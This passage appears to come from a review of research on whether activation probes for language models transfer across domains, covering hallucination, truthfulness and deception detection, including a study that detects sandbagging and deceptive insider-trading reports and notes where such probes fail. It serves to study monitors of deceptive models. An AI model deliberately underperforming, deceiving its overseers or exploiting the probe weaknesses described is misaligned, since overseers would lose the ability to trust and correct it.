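The weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. For centred data, the weighted version equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test domain. One of those probes was trained on labelled data from that domain, so the measure can explain why a probe transferred but can't be used to predict transfer when target labels are unavailable.

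Other tests differ widely in how much accuracy probes lose:

- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across six domains when detecting made-up answers.
- *ICR Probe* (2025) finds smaller average drops, between 8.6% and 11.7%, for three methods of detecting such answers.
- *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop when predicting the proficiency of language learners, and suggests that the probes had relied on the language and topic of the texts.
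- *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds broad transfer between grammatical phenomena. At the end of a sentence, probes were on average only 6.6% more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on.

The format of the text can matter as well as its subject. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports difficulties with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

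### Finding the subspace that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether there is a shared subspace that source training misses. They trained probes on activations from role-played deception and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about *sandbagging* (deliberately performing below one's ability). They computed the first 100 principal components of the source activations and trained probes on different subsets of them. The table gives AUROC for the two harder targets.

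| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the source, all features | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| trained on the source, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| trained on the source, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| trained on the target, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

With about 15 components, a source-trained probe came close to a target-trained one, so the relation between those components and the label must be similar enough in both domains for the same weights to work. But Yoo and Skapars needed target labels to find these components. Choosing the components with the most variance gave much worse results on both targets, and choosing those with the largest weights in the source probe did about as well as using all the features.

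For the second row of the table, a language model described what each component seemed to encode, based on the source texts with the highest and lowest values on it. The model then judged how well that contrast would carry over to other settings. Using this outside knowledge closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. All these results come from one model and one source dataset.

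Another way to bring in outside knowledge is to remove a direction that ought to be irrelevant. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) subtract the part of an answer's representation that points in the same direction as the question's. Probes on the remainder transferred best to new domains, beating the best earlier probe by up to 21% on a biology dataset. Within a domain, adding the question back worked best. The question thus resembles feature b, which is useful where its relation to the label is known but risky elsewhere.

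None of these probes needed matched features, but matching helped in one case where the activations came from two different models. In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one vision-language model to recognise when it was about to mention an object that isn't in the image, then applied the detector to another model and another set of images. The detector transferred poorly on the original activations, but Subspace Alignment kept false alarms low. The same coordinate may not mean the same thing in two separately trained models, so the alignment has to create the shared representation that a single frozen model would otherwise supply. The alignment could still swap the two classes, as it did with the rotated clusters.
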